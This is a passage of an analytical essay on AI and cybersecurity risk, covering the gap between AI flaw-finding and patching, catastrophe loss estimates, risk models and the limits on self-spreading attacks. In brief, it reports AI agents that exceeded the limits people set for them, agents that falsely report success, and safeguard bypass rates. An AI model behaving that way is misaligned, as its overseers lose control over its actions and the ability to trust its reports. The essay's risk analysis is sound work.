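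The ledger also lists more than 1,600 duplicates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as flaws that Anthropic's own search had found twice. VulnCheck instead takes them as a sign that other people found the flaws while Anthropic waited. Better evidence for that claim is that maintainers had patched 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them.

Glasswing's partners found far more flaws in their own software, reporting at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that the data came from 33 organisations and that there had been over 9,300 patches in total. That is about 7% of the flaws found by the partners and Anthropic together, but the true share is higher, because fewer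 than half of the partners said how many flaws they had patched. Anthropic thinks the full number of flaws is at least five times as large, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

### Why fixing lags behind finding

A model can flag thousands of flaws in weeks, but people have to do most of the work that follows. They reproduce each flaw, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. A maintainer, often a volunteer, then has to understand the report, change the code without breaking anything and release a new version. Anthropic found that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly.

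Reports from other people's AI tools add to the queue. The Atlantic Council reports that the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, said the rate of security reports had doubled in a year. Anthropic has since begun sending some projects findings that no person has checked. Of 34 such reports that curl published, its developers rejected 19 as not being security flaws, confirmed six, all of low severity, and had yet to assess the other nine.

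Companies that fix their own code can move much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers of another Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The shortage is therefore mainly of people with the time and authority to change the code, and it is worst in free software that nobody is paid to maintain.

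A finished patch protects only those who install it. In its 2024 report on data breaches, the telecoms company Verizon found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be using. Attackers are much quicker. Mandiant found that they took an average of 63 days after a patch came out to start using the flaw in 2018 and 2019, but only five days in 2023. If organisations patch at a constant rate, with half done after 55 days, then after five days

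2^(−5/55), or about 94%,

of the vulnerable systems are still open. Sometimes there is no gap at all. In the first half of 2025, VulnCheck found that attackers had used nearly a third of the newly exploited flaws on or before the day of publication.

From January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Anthropic argues that when one model finds a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so secrecy protects users for less time. It will also release full technical details 30 days after a patch, instead of 45. At the patching pace Verizon reported, about 69% of systems would still be unpatched at that point, compared with 57% under the old rule. The change makes sense only if attackers would have found many of the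 flaws anyway, and Anthropic has not published how often others find the same flaws.

So far attackers have used few of the flaws that AI found. Todd reports that VulnCheck confirmed attacks on 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%, roughly the same share as for flaws in general. Aviv Nahum, the head of a security firm, explained that attackers choose flaws they can reach and profit from. The low share is reassuring about the flaws defenders have announced, but it is weak evidence about those that attackers find with their own models and keep secret.

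### Three estimates of the worst case

Lloyd's, the London insurance market, working with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, published an estimate in October 2023 that a successful attack on a major payments system would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. That figure is a weighted average of three versions of the scenario, with losses ranging from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. World output is a little over $100 trillion a year, so the average loss is less than 1% of five years' output and the largest is about 3%. Bostrom's definition of devastation requires world output to fall by more than half for over a decade.

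The $3.5 trillion estimate assumes that the attack succeeds, and most of the loss is economic growth that never happens. Lloyd's considered the attack plausible but unlikely. If, for illustration, it had a one in 30 chance of happening within five years, the expected loss over that period would be about $117 billion, or $23 billion a year.

In a narrower 2020 study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Thomas Eisenbach, Anna Kovner and Michael Junho Lee used records of payments between US banks to simulate an attack that leaves one large bank able to receive payments but not send them for a day. Other banks count on that money to make their own payments, so they run short while the attacked bank accumulates cash. An attack on any one of the five most active banks significantly affected 38% of the network on average. If the other banks reacted by holding on to their cash, the missed payments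 could exceed 2.5 times daily US GDP.

The study is good evidence that one bank's failure can spread to many others within a day, the sort of cascade a small group might want to start, but it is not an estimate of the damage. Most of the missing payments would go through once the bank recovered, and the central bank could lend to banks that ran short. The harm would grow quickly if the problem lasted for weeks or if the attackers corrupted the records of who owed what.

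In 2024 Tom Johansmeyer, who studies cyber insurance, listed about 20 cyber catastrophes since 1998 and estimated their total cost at around $310 billion, adjusted for inflation, or about $12 billion a year. The loss in the Lloyd's scenario is 11 times that total. The total is uncertain because many of his figures for early worms rest on rough estimates from the time.

Anthropic puts the cost of ordinary cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year but admits that the figure is hard to estimate. If that is even roughly right, one year of separate attacks costs more than 25 years of cascades and other large shared failures.

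### Why modelled losses exceed recorded ones

Modelled losses and actual losses measure different things. A modeller can assume that an attacker gains full access to a payments system and keeps it, but real attackers usually fail at some step, and their victims improvise, as Ukrainian crews did when they restored power by hand. Models of lost growth also include effects on companies far removed from the attack, which counts of actual losses rarely include.

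The record is also short enough that it could easily miss rare events. If a $3.5 trillion attack has one chance in 30 of happening every five years, the chance of seeing none in 25 years is (29/30)^5, or about 84%. The absence of such an attack so far is therefore consistent with Lloyd's estimate. The yearly averages are also fairly close, at $23 billion in the illustration and $12 billion in the record.

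How much the record says about larger events depends on how quickly they become rarer as they grow. Suppose that 20 events in 25 years cost more than $1 billion each, and that the share of them costing more than x billion is

(1/x)^a

If *a* is 1, an event ten times as large is a tenth as common, and a loss of $3.5 trillion happens about once in 4,400 years. If *a* is 0.5, it happens about once in 74 years, or roughly sixty times as often. None of the events on Johansmeyer's list reached $100 billion, which counts somewhat against the lower value. But if *a* is 0.5, the chance that 20 events all stay below $100 billion is still 0.9^20, or about 12%, so these 20 rough estimates are too few to rule it out.

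The past is also a weaker guide if AI changes the attackers. AI could make catastrophes more frequent or make a larger share of them severe, and the historical average would not reflect either change for some years.

### A model of what AI adds

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* tries to estimate the change in advance. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, several of them at the research organisation SaferAI, calculate the expected yearly loss from one type of attack as

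attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They work in six steps:

1. They choose the types of attack to model. There are nine, from phishing by amateurs to sabotage of large infrastructure and espionage by leading states.
2. They break each attack into stages, such as getting in and running malicious code. The attacker has to succeed at every stage.
3. They estimate the loss without useful AI, mostly from records of past attacks.
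4. They choose tests of AI ability that can stand in for skill at each stage. One consists of 40 hacking puzzles and the other of 40 real software flaws.
5. They ask experts how each number in the formula would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks of a given difficulty.
6. They combine the answers by drawing random values from each expert's range many times, which gives a spread of possible losses rather than a single figure.

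Small improvements in different parts of an attack can multiply into a large increase in expected loss. In an invented example, an attack with five stages that each succeed 60% of the time succeeds overall in 0.6^5, or about 8%, of attempts. If AI raises each stage to 75%, the overall rate becomes 24%, three times as high. If AI also increases the number of attackers by 50% and the number of attempts each one makes by 50%, the expected loss is nearly seven times the original.

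Nine human experts made estimates for one of the nine attack types, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. To produce estimates on a larger scale, the team also had AI models simulate experts, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values. The models' estimates of the chances of success were close to the human experts' estimates. But the models often gave much smaller increases in the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, and their estimates also showed less uncertainty. Results based on the models' estimates may therefore be too low and understate the uncertainty.

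The AI of late 2025 increased the expected loss for seven of the nine attack types, and an AI that could reliably solve every task in the tests increased it significantly further. All four numbers in the formula contributed to the increase. In the model, AI did not consistently help beginners more than experts. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, which is sensible because the human experts disagreed widely about quantities, especially for the hardest tasks.

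The formula's more basic limitation for cascades is that it treats attacks as separate, so doubling the attempts doubles the loss. None of the nine scenarios describes an attack in which each victim infects others. NotPetya would count as one attempt by one group, with nearly all of its roughly $10 billion cost entered as damage per success. A small rise in the chance of infecting the next victim could turn an outbreak that dies out into one that grows, and the formula doesn't capture that threshold.

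Newer forecasts predict AI capability rather than financial losses. In May 2026, Anthropic predicted that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview. If open-weight models stay about a year behind, as they were in the self-replication tests by Air and colleagues, anyone could run a comparable model by around spring 2027. To estimate the resulting losses, forecasters would still need to know how many people would use the model to attack and how many flaws would remain unfixed.

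### Why attackers rarely get speed, force and control together

In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues that cyberattacks have disappointed the people who order them because improving an operation's speed, the intensity of its effects or control over those effects usually weakens the other two. The attacker has to make somebody else's system do something it wasn't designed to do. It takes time to learn the system well enough to cause serious damage, and more time to make sure the damage is confined to the intended target. An attacker who hurries is more likely to miss something, fail or affect the wrong people.

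Maschmeyer tested the argument on Russia's five major disruptive cyber operations against Ukraine up to that time, and found that the trade-off had limited the strategic value of all five. The earlier cases mostly fit the argument too. The attackers in Ukraine needed months to prepare outages that lasted hours. Slammer was extremely fast, but it carried no destructive instructions and its author could not steer it. NotPetya was fast and destructive, but it spread to companies its makers had probably not meant to attack.

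That last case also shows why the theory is only partly reassuring. Maschmeyer asks whether cyberattacks are useful to states, which usually want to hurt a particular enemy. People who want as much damage as possible don't need control, so they can give it up for speed and force.

AI weakens one cause of the trade-off, which is the time attackers need to learn unfamiliar systems. This learning makes up much of the preparation, and Claroty's refrigeration test and the fastest ARTEX intrusions suggest that AI can shorten it greatly. An attacker who learns faster can use the time saved to make the attack more forceful or more careful.

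But AI agents have made control harder in other ways. OpenAI's agents and the Toronto worm both exceeded the limits people had set for them. Agents on ARTEX falsely report success, so someone who relies on them may not know what an attack has done. Physical damage still requires knowledge of how real equipment will respond, and a mistake may alert the people running that equipment.

AI probably lets attackers get more speed and force for the same effort, but there is little evidence yet that it gives them more control. If so, it adds more to the risk of runaway cascades than to the risk of precise attacks by states, which require control.

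### When more investment helps defenders

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that in several fields, including the search for software flaws, large improvements by both attackers and defenders favour attackers at first and defenders later.

A simple version shows why. Suppose a program has N flaws, and each side finds any given flaw with chance x, independently of the other. If defenders fix everything they find, the number of flaws that attackers can use is

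N x (1 − x)

When attackers and defenders both search little, attackers find few flaws to use. The share of flaws they can use peaks at a quarter, when each side finds half of them. When each side finds 90%, attackers can use only 9%, because defenders have already fixed most of what attackers find.

Project Glasswing suggests adding a term. If defenders fix only a share q of the flaws they find, attackers can use

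N x (1 − q x)

This peaks at x = 1/(2q). When q is below one half, the peak lies beyond x = 1, so more searching by both sides always leaves attackers with more flaws to use. Of the flaws Anthropic had reported by November, 12% had been patched. If q is 0.12, attackers could eventually use 88% of all the flaws. Mozilla fixed everything it reported finding, so its q was close to 1. The same AI model may therefore make a well-funded browser safer while making a neglected library more dangerous.

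The 12% figure is too low for the long run because it will rise as maintainers work through recent reports. It is also too high in one respect, because it doesn't account for people who fail to install patches. Attackers and defenders also don't search independently. If they use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, so defenders' fixes will remove more of the flaws that attackers would have used.

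An attacker may also need only one flaw. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, attackers and defenders each independently find 99% of them, and defenders fix all they find. The chance that attackers find at least one flaw the defenders missed is 1 − (1 − 0.0099)^100, or about 63%. If each side finds 99.9%, the chance falls to about 10%. Defenders get most of the benefit only when the search is nearly complete, and each new version of the software may add flaws.

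Much like Garfinkel and Dafoe, Anthropic expects AI to make software far safer eventually, after a dangerous period in which people find flaws faster than they fix them. Anthropic sells models that find these flaws, so its optimism deserves some caution. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and objects that Anthropic withholds too much data for outsiders to check its claims. If he is right about other models, attackers may already be able to find more flaws than Anthropic assumes.

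### Limits that hold in practice

**Varied software** limits a worm that relies on one flaw, because the worm can infect only machines that have it. In the growth model, K is proportional to the share of contacted machines that are vulnerable. If four equally common programs replace one, a worm that attacks a single program spreads at a quarter of its former speed, and it dies out if defenders clean machines faster than it infects new ones. AI weakens this limit because an adaptive worm can attack all four programs. An open-weight model makes the problem worse, since copies can keep adapting on stolen computers and no company can interrupt them. Adapting is still slow, however, as the Toronto worm's 38-hour doubling time shows. Programs that look different may also share an open-source library, and therefore its flaws. Mythos Preview found a critical flaw in one such library, wolfSSL, whose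 code runs on billions of devices.

**Separating networks** limits the spread of even a very capable AI worm, because a copy can't infect a machine it can't reach. Separation works especially well against a worm that has to contact a model elsewhere. A worm that carries an open-weight model could avoid that need only by capturing a suitable processor in each section of the network. The weak points are the connections people have deliberately allowed, such as the access ConnectWise's customers had given its backup service.

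**Automatic shut-offs.** Trading halts, protective devices on power lines and staged releases can act before people understand what is happening. Those that respond to a price, a voltage or a crashed computer work the same way whether or not an AI caused the problem, so open-weight models do little to weaken them. Attackers can still disable shut-offs that depend on software, and the people who attacked French food shops switched off the alarms. A badly designed shut-off can also spread a failure, as when Iberian power stations disconnected one after another.

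An AI company can limit the damage by refusing requests, watching for misuse and closing accounts. Todd reports that in Anthropic's own tests on multi-stage attacks, its safeguards stopped the publicly available model at the first prompt every time. They stopped 46 of 50 attempts at the access level for vetted defenders, and none at the level for vetted penetration testers, where the model completed 34. The protection therefore depends largely on whom the company approves and whether anyone steals their accounts. Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards can also block defenders' legitimate work, such as authorised penetration tests.

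Open-weight models remove this limit, and anyone who downloads one can also retrain it to stop refusing requests. If closed models stay ahead of open ones, defenders still gain some time because they can use the best models first. That was the reasoning behind Glasswing, but a head start of about a year does little to help a project that takes four years to clear its backlog.

**Backups.** A good backup turns permanent data loss into a temporary outage, but it can't make stolen information secret again, and restoring thousands of machines may take days or weeks. Attackers often go after backups as well. In a 2024 survey by the security firm Sophos, 94% of organisations hit by ransomware said the attackers had tried to reach their backups, and more than half of those attempts succeeded. Open-weight models could make it easier to search a network for backups, but even a very capable model can't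 erase a disconnected disk. Maersk was able to recover because a copy in Ghana happened to be disconnected, and companies can keep disconnected copies on purpose.

Most criminals have a reason to limit the damage, because they want victims who can still pay. An attack that brought down the banks would also cut off the attackers' income, and a very large one would bring police and armies after them. Ransom payments are small compared with the worst-case estimates of damage. The cryptocurrency-tracing firm Chainalysis counted about $814 million in 2024, down from $1.25 billion the year before.

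Cheap AI makes many small organisations worth attacking for money. Suppose one attack in 20 leads to a payment. If each attempt takes $10,000 worth of skilled work, the average payment has to exceed $200,000 for the attacker to profit. If an open-weight model cuts the cost to $300, the average payment only has to exceed $6,000. That points to more separate attacks rather than one enormous one. But the need to be paid has never restrained states at war, people who want destruction for its own sake or agents that nobody is directing. A lower cost removes one of the few obstacles they faced that didn't depend on their motives.
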